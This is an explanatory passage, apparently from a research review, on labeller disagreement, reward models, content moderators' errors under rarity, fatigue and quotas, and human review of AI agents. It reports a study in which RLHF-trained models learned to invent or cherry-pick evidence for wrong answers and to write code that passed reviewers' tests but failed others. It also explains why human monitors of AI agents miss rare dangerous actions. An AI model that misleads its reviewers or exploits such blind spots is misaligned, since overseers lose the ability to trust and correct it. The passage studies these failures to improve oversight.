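Baig and colleagues found that agreement rose to 68% for judgments that researchers made after discussion and with "strong" confidence. They credit the combination of discussion and confidence ratings, but the evidence for discussion is weak. Across all judgments, agreement after discussion was 49%, slightly lower than before. Among strong-confidence judgments, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after, based on only 76 and 65 comparisons, so the rise could easily be chance. Their clearest result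 is that researchers who felt sure of a judgment after discussing it were more likely to agree with colleagues who hadn't taken part in that discussion.

The discussions also gave some idea of why the researchers disagreed. An AI model sorted the transcripts by cause:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| Confusing text, or doubt about how far the proposal answered its prompt | 11% |
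| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading, unclear text and missing knowledge together explained 37% of the disagreements. Another 44% came from different expectations or priorities, which careful reading wouldn't remove. An experiment could, in principle, settle at least the differences in expectations.

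The researchers may also have had too little time. They had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals individually and an hour to discuss them, a total of ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

Baig and colleagues wanted to use the judgments to test AI models, so they kept only pairs where a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels.

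This gap shows that models are worse than researchers at predicting what other researchers prefer, but it doesn't show that models have worse research judgment. *TasteVal* (2026) scores research taste by how experiments turn out rather than by what experts think, and the best model scores higher than the experts.

Baig and colleagues also had trouble with noisy labels when they compared AI-written proposals with human ones. Each side won about half the time, but the researchers agreed with each other only about half the time as well, so guessing could have produced the same result. The team concluded that the tie was mostly noise, which makes it weak evidence that the proposals were equally good.

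### What a reward model learns from disagreement

Developers usually train a reward model so that the difference between two answers' scores matches how often people prefer one to the other. If people choose answer A over answer B with probability *p*, then

score of A − score of B = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Suppose everyone would prefer A on reflection, but labellers choose B by mistake 15% of the time. A wins 85% of comparisons, and the difference in scores is 1.73. If labellers make this mistake 30% of the time, the difference shrinks to 0.85, but A still scores higher. The reward model may be trained on this particular pair only once, but its training data includes thousands of similar pairs, and random mistakes largely cancel out across them. The mistakes still cost money, because the developer needs several times as many labels to be equally sure that A is better.

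Errors that labellers share don't cancel out. If 60% of labellers choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one, the reward model will score the wrong answer higher by 0.41. Collecting more labels from the same kind of people will make that estimate more precise but won't correct the error. Sap and colleagues found a similar problem with Perspective API, a popular toxicity detector, whose scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people with more racist beliefs.

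Training can also exaggerate the majority's taste. Suppose 60% of labellers like confident answers and 40% like cautious ones, and neither group is wrong. A developer then trains a chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In theory, the best the chatbot can do is

new odds = old odds × e^(score difference / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot starts out giving confident and cautious answers equally often, a β of 1 leads to confident answers 60% of the time, the same split as among the labellers. With a weaker penalty, a β of 0.1, it will give confident answers 98% of the time. The 40% who prefer caution have almost no influence on what it writes.

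When 60% of moderators would remove a kind of post and 40% would keep it, about 40% of those posts stay up, and users see an inconsistent platform. A chatbot trained on similarly divided labels can respond the same way every time, which makes the disagreement harder to notice.

### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a model trains on flawed human approval, using two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. People had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program. They could run the programs and earned more for correct judgments.

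The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. A specialised one imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and a general one learned from the preferences of users of the website Chatbot Arena about all sorts of answers. There weren't enough human judgments to train a reward model for programming. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests.

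In all three versions, reviewers approved more of the model's work after training, but the work was barely more correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
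| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

With the specialised reward model, reviewers ended up wrong more than half the time on a question with two options, which is worse than chance. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers. In programming, it wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the reviewers' own tests but failed others.

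Measuring how often reviewers agree would not have revealed this. When reviewers approve 41% of wrong answers, two of them working independently will agree on 52% of those answers. When they approve 65%, agreement rises slightly, to 55%, because more reviewers are making the same mistake.

These experiments show that the effect can arise from ordinary training, without anyone trying to build a deceptive model, but they don't show how large it is in current chatbots. The models were small and are now old, and reviewers with more time might have caught more errors. The programming result also comes from a stand-in for human judgment, although the stand-in matched reviewers' decisions almost as well as the reviewers matched each other's.

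### Remove disagreement or model it?

TASTE handled disagreement by discarding the least clear pairs. That makes sense if most disagreements are mistakes, because noisy labels would make any model look bad. But it also limits the test to proposals that a confident researcher found easy to tell apart. A reward model trained on labels filtered this way would learn little about close calls. If people disagree because their values differ, filtering also removes the cases where a minority sees things differently.

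In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) propose keeping the disagreement and deciding openly whose view should count. They argue that the usual majority vote already makes this decision implicitly. They cite earlier work on a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 on a common measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Its score fell to 0.73 once the researchers properly accounted for labellers outside the majority.

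Jury learning works in four steps:

1. A model learns from past labels to predict how each individual labeller would rate a new comment.
2. The person in charge of the classifier fills a jury of 12 by characteristics, for example six women and six men, with three jurors from each of four racial groups.
3. The system draws labellers who fit those seats, predicts their ratings and averages them.
4. It repeats the draw 100 times and uses the median jury's verdict, so that one unusual jury doesn't decide the case.

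To see what juries people would choose, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 volunteer moderators, most of them from the chat platform Discord, and analysed the juries of 16. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the pool of labellers behind the original dataset, which was 74% white. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. Reversals were more common on divisive comments. Pairs of labellers disagreed 46% of the time about comments whose verdict changed and 37% of the time about the rest.

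With diverse juries, 13.6% of decisions changed, but the study had no reference answer to show whether they improved. Some of the reversals may also have come from changing the model rather than the jury, because the standard classifier was a different model. Comparing a diverse jury with a 74% white one, both using the new system, would isolate the effect of the jury's composition.

Researchers also dispute whether demographic groups are the right way to fill the seats. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) found that information about labellers' backgrounds did not significantly improve a model that already learned to predict individual toxicity ratings. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that individuals think like the average member of their group. If knowing that a labeller is a woman does little to help predict her ratings, reserving six seats for women doesn't guarantee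 any particular point of view. In Sap and colleagues' first study, too, race had only a small effect, and people's beliefs were much more strongly related to their ratings.

Gordon and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. Their system predicts the judgments of individuals rather than groups, and it shows users how much members of a group disagree with each other. But users still choose jurors by group, so the criticism partly applies. Choosing jurors by belief might work better, but someone would have to decide which beliefs to include. Few people would want the jury for a hate speech filter to include those who score highest on a scale of racist beliefs in proportion to their share of the population.

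Gordon and colleagues accept that a user who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier. They claim only that an explicit choice is better than an accidental one, and they want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries so that others can object. That is reasonable for questions such as whether a joke is offensive, but much less useful when labellers disagree about whether a drug dose is safe, because the developer then needs to find out who is right.

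## Do reviewers miss more when they are tired or when violations are rare?

A single reviewer can also be inconsistent. A moderator who removes a threat at 9 a.m. might approve a similar one at 5 p.m., or after 500 harmless posts in a row. Psychologists have proposed four effects that could cause this.

The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection as a person keeps watching for rare signals. In the low-prevalence effect, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they have just started work. Prevalence-induced concept change has the opposite effect, as people broaden their idea of something when it becomes rare and start to flag cases they used to let pass. Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions wears people down and worsens their later ones. The evidence is strongest for the low-prevalence effect, while decision fatigue failed a large and careful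 test in 2025.

### How a skilled reviewer can miss half the violations

Signal detection theory separately measures how well a reviewer can tell violations from acceptable posts and how much evidence the reviewer wants before flagging a post. Suppose we score the reviewer's impression of how bad each post is. Acceptable posts average 0 and violations average 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages, here 2, is the reviewer's sensitivity. The reviewer flags every post that scores above some threshold.

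With a threshold of 1, the reviewer catches 84% of violations and wrongly flags 16% of acceptable posts. Raising the threshold to 2 reduces wrong flags to 2% of acceptable posts, but the reviewer then catches only 50% of violations. The reviewer is as skilled as before, because the sensitivity is still 2.

A higher threshold makes sense when violations are rare. If all mistakes count equally, the threshold that produces the fewest is

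threshold = *d* / 2 + ln((1 − *p*) / *p*) / *d*

where *d* is the sensitivity and *p* is the prevalence of violations. When half the posts are violations, the best threshold is 1. At a prevalence of 12% it is 2, and at 1% it is 3.3. The table shows what would happen with 10,000 posts, 100 of them violations.

| Threshold | Violations caught | False alarms | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 1,571 | 1,587 |
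| 2 | 50 | 225 | 275 |
| 3.3 | 10 | 5 | 95 |

At 1% prevalence, the reviewer who misses 90% of the violations makes the fewest total mistakes and has an accuracy above 99%. Scoring reviewers on overall accuracy therefore rewards them for missing violations. If a missed violation were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best likelihood-ratio threshold for flagging an output would fall back to 1.

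### Rare targets in the laboratory

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner ran the founding experiment on the low-prevalence effect in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports that their participants missed 7% of targets when half the searches contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Other researchers have often found the same pattern. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, participants found 58% of targets when half the searches contained one and 40% when a tenth did.

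Fleck and Mitroff (2007) raised an early objection in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*. They argued that people miss rare targets because they get so used to answering "no" that they respond too quickly, not because they fail to see the targets. When participants could correct their last answer, they caught their mistakes. But Wolfe and two colleagues replied in 2009 that people still frequently missed some types of rare target when they could correct themselves, which suggests that an undo button would not solve the whole problem.

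*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds were 1.8 standard deviations higher, a very large effect. (These standard deviations describe variation between participants, so the number isn't on the same scale as the thresholds in the table.) Sensitivity hardly changed. The estimated difference was 0.13, with a margin of error that included zero.

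The true shift may be smaller than 1.8. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when researchers don't publish weak results, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. They think the pattern is more likely to come from differences between experiments than from missing studies. Either way, they expect nearly all future studies to find a shift in the same direction.

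People use a higher threshold when targets are rare. They also give up searching sooner, as Wolfe (2022) points out in *How one block of trials influences the next*. A moderator who skims the last ten minutes of a long video can miss a violation there at any threshold.

Experience offers only limited protection. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and drivers are more likely to miss road hazards when hazards are rare. Zsido, Hout and colleagues (2024) found in *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* that people missed rare threatening targets just as they missed rare harmless ones. But a threatening picture can't hurt anyone, so the result might not apply to a reviewer who knows that a miss could lead to deaths.

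Most of these experiments used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, which is high compared with many real searches. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, some of them much rarer. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These figures reflect the rarity of each item rather than of illegal items overall, so a moderator who removes spam all day might still overlook a kind of violation that comes up once a month. Rarity might not explain the whole gap, because the rarest items may have been harder to recognise for other reasons, including lack of practice.

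### When fewer violations make people see more

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the opposite effect. They showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue dots rarer for some of the students. By the end, those students were calling dots blue that they had called "not blue" at the start. Students who saw a steady share of blue dots didn't change.

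That is a small sample, but Levari and colleagues found the effect in all seven of their studies. It persisted when they warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, and even when they paid participants to be consistent. It also appeared when people judged whether faces were threatening. In the study closest to content moderation, participants read 240 research proposals and decided whether to allow each one. As unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

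Whether people get immediate feedback seems to explain much of the conflict with the low-prevalence effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that as members of a category grew rare, people widened the category if they got no feedback and narrowed it if they did. When targets are rare, people who get feedback after every answer learn that "no" is nearly always correct and that most of their mistakes are false alarms, so they make fewer false alarms. Caruso and colleagues likewise found a larger threshold shift in studies that gave feedback after every answer.

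In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 people with relevant professional experience, mostly medical technologists, to identify abnormal blood cells. After 120 images, the share of abnormal cells dropped from 50% to 20%. With feedback, both groups became stricter about calling a cell abnormal, although the professionals' thresholds moved less. Without feedback, neither group's threshold changed reliably.

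Concept change didn't appear here, and results elsewhere have been inconsistent. Lyu and colleagues describe three studies in which people judged, without feedback, whether two photographs showed the same person. In one study people widened the category, in another the effect was small, and in the third there was none. Concept change looks most robust when people haven't been told how common the targets are and there's no clear right answer, as with blueness or research ethics. People who know that targets are rare can become stricter even without feedback.

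Participants who had just finished a block with feedback and rare abnormal cells also stayed strict about calling cells abnormal in the next block, even though half of its cells were abnormal and they no longer got feedback. If moderators react the same way, someone who moves from a queue with few violations to one with many may keep approving too much.

### Two hours watching a clock

Research on the vigilance decrement began in 1943, when Norman Mackworth started to investigate why British airmen watching radar screens were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He had people watch a pointer move around a clock-like dial and report its occasional double steps. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that sessions lasted more than two hours and that even highly motivated people made mistakes.

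*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since Mackworth's work on vigilance. Mackworth found that performance reliably declined after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. Feedback therefore helps people who have been watching for a long time, but it also strengthens the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more targets when they are rare.

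Later researchers have repeatedly confirmed that detection falls, but they still disagree about why. People may raise their threshold, lose sensitivity or stop paying attention for short periods. In 1995 See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that measured sensitivity usually fell over a session, by 0.71 standard deviations on average.

Brief lapses could produce much of that decline. Suppose the reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 1 daydreams through a fifth of the items. Recall falls from 84% to 67%, and false alarms fall from 16% to 13%. The standard formula would then put the reviewer's sensitivity at about 1.6, although it is still 2 whenever they are paying attention. When researchers reanalysed one large dataset with a method that allows for lapses, lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity.

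A higher threshold can also look like a loss of sensitivity. It should reduce both hits and false alarms, but people make almost no false alarms in easy tasks, so only the hits can fall. Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to spot words for four-legged animals. For one group, they added near-misses, words for animals without four legs, which caused more false alarms. When the analysis included only the targets and near-misses, the threshold still rose over time but sensitivity didn't fall. Klein and Feltmate accept that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts of this kind, but think it's unwarranted to conclude that all of them are.

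Mackworth's double steps were over in a moment, while a post stays on the screen until the moderator decides. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws a similar contrast with mammograms, which stay in view while the doctor reads them. A radar operator can miss a submarine by looking away, but looking away from a queue only slows a moderator down, unless they approve posts without reading them. The vigilance decrement should therefore matter more when moderating live video than when working through a queue of reported comments.

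Rarity and time on the job can also reinforce each other. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. People became less willing to report a larger disc as the session went on, especially when larger discs were rare, but their ability to tell the discs apart stayed the same.

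### Nurses at the end of a shift

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from an Israeli parole board. Prisoners had a much better chance of parole if the board heard their case early in the day or just after a food break, as *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* describes. The researchers thought that tired judges fall back on the safe option of keeping people in prison. Most critics argued that the study had overestimated the effect. Other teams later found that doctors prescribed more antibiotics and opioids towards the end of the day.

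A common weakness of such studies is that the cases can change during the day along with the person judging them. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. The nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight. Tired nurses might be more cautious, but people who call at midnight may also be sicker, and other clinics are closed.

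To avoid this problem, the team compared nurses who were taking calls at the same time in the afternoon. Some were near the end of a morning shift and had worked an average of 6.5 hours, while others had worked about 36 minutes. The system assigned callers to whichever nurse was available, so both groups got a similar mix of cases. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after a break. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings and more often choose their own usual rating for each type of complaint. The journal *Communications Psychology* accepted the plan before the team had access to the new data, so they couldn't adjust the predictions to fit the results.

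Neither prediction came true. Nurses' urgency ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher at the end of a shift, and the data are hard to reconcile with a difference of more than about 0.1. Ratings were slightly lower before a break than after it, the opposite of the prediction. By contrast, Emil Persson, one of the researchers, had earlier reported that the share of patients an orthopaedic clinic scheduled for surgery fell from about 40% to 20% over half a day.

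Andersson and colleagues calculate that the results were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one. That ratio probably overstates the evidence for no effect, because the rival hypothesis included enormous effects that nobody expected, which made it fit the results less well. Of the 231,076 calls in the headline sample, the main tests used only a small share, with 9,648 in the shift comparison and fewer than 5,000 in the break comparison. These were still enough to rule out anything like the earlier surgery result.

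A reviewer in Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File* worried that some of the supposedly fresh nurses could have been working for hours by late afternoon. The average of 36 minutes suggests that few had. The breaks are less certain, because the researchers had to infer them from gaps between calls, which nurses could also have spent on paperwork.

The study is strong evidence against the claim that a few hours of hard decisions noticeably change people's judgment in most kinds of work. It didn't show that tired people judge as well as rested ones, because nobody checked whether the nurses' ratings were correct. A tired nurse who rated one caller too high and the next too low would leave the average unchanged. Some studies do report a loss of accuracy. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts,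 in which financial analysts were less accurate when they issued many in one day. But analysts may issue many forecasts on days when companies are unusually hard to predict, so fatigue may not be the cause.

Klein and Feltmate report that even partial sleep loss has moderate to large effects on a simple reaction-time test. A moderator who has slept badly before a night shift may well miss more violations, whether or not decision fatigue is real.

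### How much of this applies to moderators?

None of these experiments tested working moderators. The nurses' work comes closest to a moderator's long shifts of repeated judgments, but they handled about 21 calls in a typical shift, with nearly five minutes between calls, while Christopher Gray's team leaders at Facebook's contractor expected 600 to 800 decisions. The nurses also had software to guide them through each case.

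It is hard to predict whether moderators will flag more or less when violations are rare. They usually learn of their mistakes only through audits and appeals, long after the decision, and many rules are vague. Both conditions favour concept change, in which people broaden a category as examples of it become rarer. But moderators also know roughly how common violations are in their queue, which favours the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. Moderators may therefore apply a narrower standard to clear violations, such as a weapon for sale, and a broader one to harassment.

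The low-prevalence effect should be weaker in a queue of flagged posts, where violations are fairly common, than in the samples Meta uses to estimate prevalence. On Instagram, nudity accounted for about one view in 1,000. If people labelling such a sample miss a larger share of violations because violations are so rare, Meta's estimates will be too low. Platforms could measure the effects of rarity and fatigue with planted test items, which some already use, by comparing recall at different prevalences and different hours of a shift.

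Research on decision times offers limited evidence about what makes a case hard. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, asked 1,854 American adults to compare pairs of made-up posts and choose the one more likely to break a hate speech policy. They typically took 11 seconds. When both posts used the same slur, or neither used one, people took 4.5 seconds longer on average, presumably because they had to weigh the topic, the target and the speaker instead. Three AI models also produced more reasoning on these pairs. The participants weren't moderators and judged only 15 pairs each, so the experiment can't show whether fatigue or rarity makes reviewers miss more violations.

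### Watching an AI system for rare failures

People who supervise AI agents face nearly all the conditions that produce the low-prevalence effect. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, to a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2. With a threshold of 1, the reviewer stops eight of the dangerous commands but also about 1,600 harmless ones. Few people would put up with that many interruptions. Raising the threshold to 2 reduces the number of harmless commands stopped to about 230, but the reviewer then catches only five of the dangerous ones.

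Reviewers also get feedback from the commands themselves. When an approved command runs without visible trouble, they learn that approval was the right choice, and when they refuse a harmless one, the work is immediately delayed. This is similar to the experiments that gave feedback after every answer, where the low-prevalence effect is strongest. The feedback can also be false, because a command that damages a backup may look like a success until somebody needs the backup. Reviewers may therefore start approving commands out of habit, even if they are well rested and understand what the commands do.

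Someone who watches an agent work without approving each step has a job more like Mackworth's clock test. The agent's actions scroll past, and a dangerous one may be over before the person looks back. They should miss more after the first half hour or so, and also when failures are rare. For people who read flagged conversations or label answers for vague qualities such as manipulativeness, concept change is a more plausible risk, particularly if nobody tells them which of their judgments were right.

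These predictions come from research on people screening baggage, examining blood cells and watching clock hands, not from studies of people monitoring AI. A direct test would be fairly simple to design but would require many decisions. Researchers could show participants commands from the same agent, vary the share that are dangerous (10%, 1% or 0.1%), and give feedback to only some participants. At 0.1%, 200 participants reviewing 1,000 commands each would see only about 200 dangerous commands in total from which to measure recall.

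If the predictions are right, human review will also distort measurements of whether AI systems are getting safer. Suppose a developer cuts serious failures from 100 in 10,000 outputs to 10, and this raises reviewers' thresholds from 1 to 2. Reviewers catch 84 failures in the old system and 5 in the new one, so a tenfold reduction looks almost seventeenfold.

Concept change would instead make progress look smaller than it is. Suppose clear failures fall from 2% of outputs to 1%, and reviewers catch all of them. Another 5% of outputs are borderline, and the share of these that reviewers flag rises from 20% to 35%. Reviewers then flag 2.75% of all outputs, down from 3%, even though clear failures have halved.

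## How do quotas and outsourcing change what reviewers decide?

Employers can also change reviewers' decisions through what they measure and pay for. A moderator with a speed target, an accuracy target and a short contract may have reasons unrelated to the post for preferring one decision. Most of the evidence on how moderators respond to these pressures comes from interviews.

### Nineteen seconds per item

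For *To let content be or not be* (2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 commercial moderators in India and watched some of them work over a shared screen. The moderators typically had to review about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That is about 19 seconds per item without breaks, and about twice the workload that Christopher Gray described at Facebook's contractor in Dublin. The moderators in India also had to be at least 95% accurate, according to the researchers' article about the study, *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025).

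One moderator of audio content could end a live stream or remove a post in two steps, but de-ranking a post, which makes it less visible without removing it, took four. If each step takes three seconds, the two extra steps use almost a third of the time available for an item. She told the researchers that she would never recommend de-ranking, and she skipped content flagged for it. Posts such as impersonations therefore often stayed fully visible until another moderator dealt with them. On some platforms, moderators instead avoided the extra steps by removing posts that only called for de-ranking.

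Moderators also took quick items first and left complicated ones waiting. This can improve their accuracy scores as well as their speed. Suppose a moderator is right on 98% of easy posts and 80% of hard ones, and a fifth of the queue is hard. Their overall accuracy is 94.4%, just below the target. If they skip half the hard posts, and skipped posts don't count, their accuracy rises to 96% even though their judgment hasn't improved.

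A supervisor had told another moderator to make sure that no words the software highlighted in yellow remained on a profile. Chatterjee and colleagues watched the moderator delete the words without considering their context. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence shows it is wrong, but she was also following instructions.

The study shows how a target can lead to a bad decision, but not how often, because the researchers didn't count errors or compare these moderators with others who had more time. Skipping a post isn't necessarily a mistake if someone else handles it an hour later. A platform could measure the effect of targets by randomly assigning moderators different ones and comparing how many planted violations they catch.

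The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without*, based on 38 interviews in India, also describes moderators working to quality and quantity targets and making decisions within seconds. The outsourcing firm TaskUs interviewed 34 of its own moderators in the Philippines and the United States. Many worried about having to rush through posts that take more interpretation, such as those on politics and harassment, and rushing could lower their accuracy scores. Some preferred graphic content because violations were easier to recognise. TaskUs has a commercial interest in blaming workflow rather than disturbing material for moderators' distress, but little reason to exaggerate how much speed reduces accuracy.

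### Learning to predict the auditor

Accuracy scores usually depend on agreement with an auditor, so a moderator who wants to keep the job has an incentive to predict what the auditor would decide, which may differ from what the rule requires. After Gray lost his argument about the picture of the baby, his safest choice was to leave the next such picture up, whatever he thought it showed.

Predicting the auditor's decisions can raise a moderator's scores while making the moderator's own decisions worse. Suppose a fifth of posts are hard, and the moderator and the auditor are always right about the rest. On hard posts, each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, so they agree on 68% of them. Now suppose the moderator learns the auditor's habits well enough to predict 90% of the auditor's decisions on these posts.

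| | Moderator's own judgment | Predicting the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score, all posts | 93.6% | 98% |
| Decisions that are actually right | 96% | 94.8% |

The moderator now easily passes a 95% target they used to fail, but makes more mistakes. The company also loses information, because disagreements between moderators and auditors can reveal an unclear rule, and those disagreements have fallen from 6.4% of posts to 2%.

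However, the scoring system's effect on accuracy depends on how accurate the auditors are. If the auditor were right about 95% of hard posts, the moderator who predicted 90% of the auditor's decisions would be right about 86% of them, up from 80%.

There is less evidence that moderators behave this way. In *Interpretation Makes All the Difference*, a thesis based on interviews with TikTok moderators, Gan (2023) argues that company culture gave the moderators new incentives to conform to the organisation's norms about decisions. That fits the mechanism, but it doesn't distinguish sincere from strategic agreement.

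A majority vote can create the same incentive. *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (Iyer, 2025) describes research on posts about the 2020–2022 war in northern Ethiopia. Fifteen former moderators said their outsourcing firm settled disagreements by majority vote, so the larger ethnic or gender group consistently won, whether or not it was right. The research also had seven people with relevant expertise label posts and then discuss their disagreements. Just over half of the labels a majority vote would have produced differed from the ones they reached through discussion. Discussion can also produce wrong labels, but to score well on these posts, a moderator scored against the majority would often have had to disagree with the experts' final label.

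### What five moderators found out about their scores

Moderators can only learn to predict auditors if they find out what the auditors decided. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) helped five former workers in Kenya and Nigeria request their personal data under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), to investigate what employers recorded and disclosed. Three had worked for Teleperformance and two for Sama, outsourcing firms that also operate in Europe.

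Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20% of monthly gross pay for meeting "set targets", but their contracts didn't specify the targets. One Teleperformance worker earned 30,000 Kenyan shillings a month (about $230), so the bonus could be up to 6,000 shillings. In one annual review, Sama gave a worker a performance rating of 0 and a raise of 1,400 shillings.

The workers said their employers monitored their performance constantly but never showed them their scores or explained how the scores were calculated. Some said they had met their targets and received no bonus, though this is hard to check without the targets and scores. Teleperformance told one worker that it had deleted performance reviews, attendance records and browsing histories after the worker's account had been inactive for a long time.

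Both companies initially replied that Kenyan law applied rather than the GDPR, then handed over some of the data. Fairwork, a project that rates working conditions, had earlier found that Sama met none of its standards, and Sama then changed 24 policies. Sama's score rose to 5 out of 10 in 2023 but fell to 3 in the next evaluation.

Five workers can't represent the industry, and several of the paper's authors belong to a moderators' union. But the companies' own contracts show that the targets are missing, so that finding doesn't depend on anyone's memory. It also suggests a limit to the previous argument, because a moderator who never sees a score has little chance to learn an auditor's habits, whereas Gray saw his errors and could argue about them. Hidden scores may instead lead moderators to do whatever their supervisor says or whatever seems least likely to attract attention.

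### Unfamiliar languages, new rules and short contracts

Outsourcing can also leave moderators judging posts they can't read, a problem that extra time wouldn't solve. An industry practitioner interviewed for *Think Outside the Data* (2025) said that their company had assigned Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they didn't understand. Companies try to match posts with moderators who speak the language, but software often misidentifies languages for which it has little data. Staff shortages also meant that the former moderators in Iyer's account often worked in languages or dialects they didn't know.

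How much this matters depends on the material. Data & Society's *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* argues that reviewers typically need no special knowledge of context to judge adult content, but do need it to judge incitement during an ethnic conflict. Reviewers can still disagree about adult content. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Blame Your Indian Content Moderator*, someone at a video streaming platform recalls removing its India team because the team had different ideas about what was too sexual. The article suggests that unclear policies may have been more to blame than culture.

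Rules also change, and TaskUs reports that its moderators found abrupt changes and other workflow problems more overwhelming than graphic content. Chatterjee and colleagues found that moderators reduced long, changing guidelines to a short list of dos and don'ts they could apply quickly. A moderator using such a list could easily keep applying an old rule after the policy changes, but neither study measured how often this happens.

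Insecure contracts make it riskier to object to a bad rule. Tighanimine and colleagues describe a Sama worker whose employer renewed the contract twice for a year and then for one week. "It's very easy to move these jobs from one place to another," the labour researcher Mark Graham told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025). Teleperformance told the Bureau that it was committed to its employees' welfare. High turnover should also mean more inexperienced reviewers, though the Reddit logs offer only weak evidence that experience improves decisions.

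Non-disclosure agreements affect decisions less directly. The two Sama workers had to keep information about employees and company operations confidential for five years after leaving, and the company could seek a court order against them if they didn't. Such agreements make it harder for moderators to compare targets with people at other firms or to report a bad policy publicly. They also weaken the evidence, because researchers hear mostly from people willing to risk legal action.

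### Five minutes to grade an essay

The workforce that moderates social media also does some AI data work. Sama sells both moderation and data labelling, and *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) reports that companies reuse moderators' work to train language models. A rushed decision about a post can therefore become training data for a chatbot.

The best recent evidence on US raters is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. They surveyed 160 data workers in 2025, including people who rate search results and chatbot answers, and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour. Employers set an "average estimated time" for each task for 69% of the workers, and more than half of these workers said it was often too short for accurate work. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks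 or passed them on for lack of time. If other labellers do the same when comparing chatbot answers, the hardest comparisons will go to workers who are willing to rush them.

On some projects, workers also lost money by being careful. A rater at the outsourcing firm Telus described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes would be paid for only five, which would cut the $14 an hour reported by another Telus worker to $7. A former worker for Outlier, a platform for AI training work, had five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length answer. In the experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues, people needed about seven minutes just to choose between two long answers.

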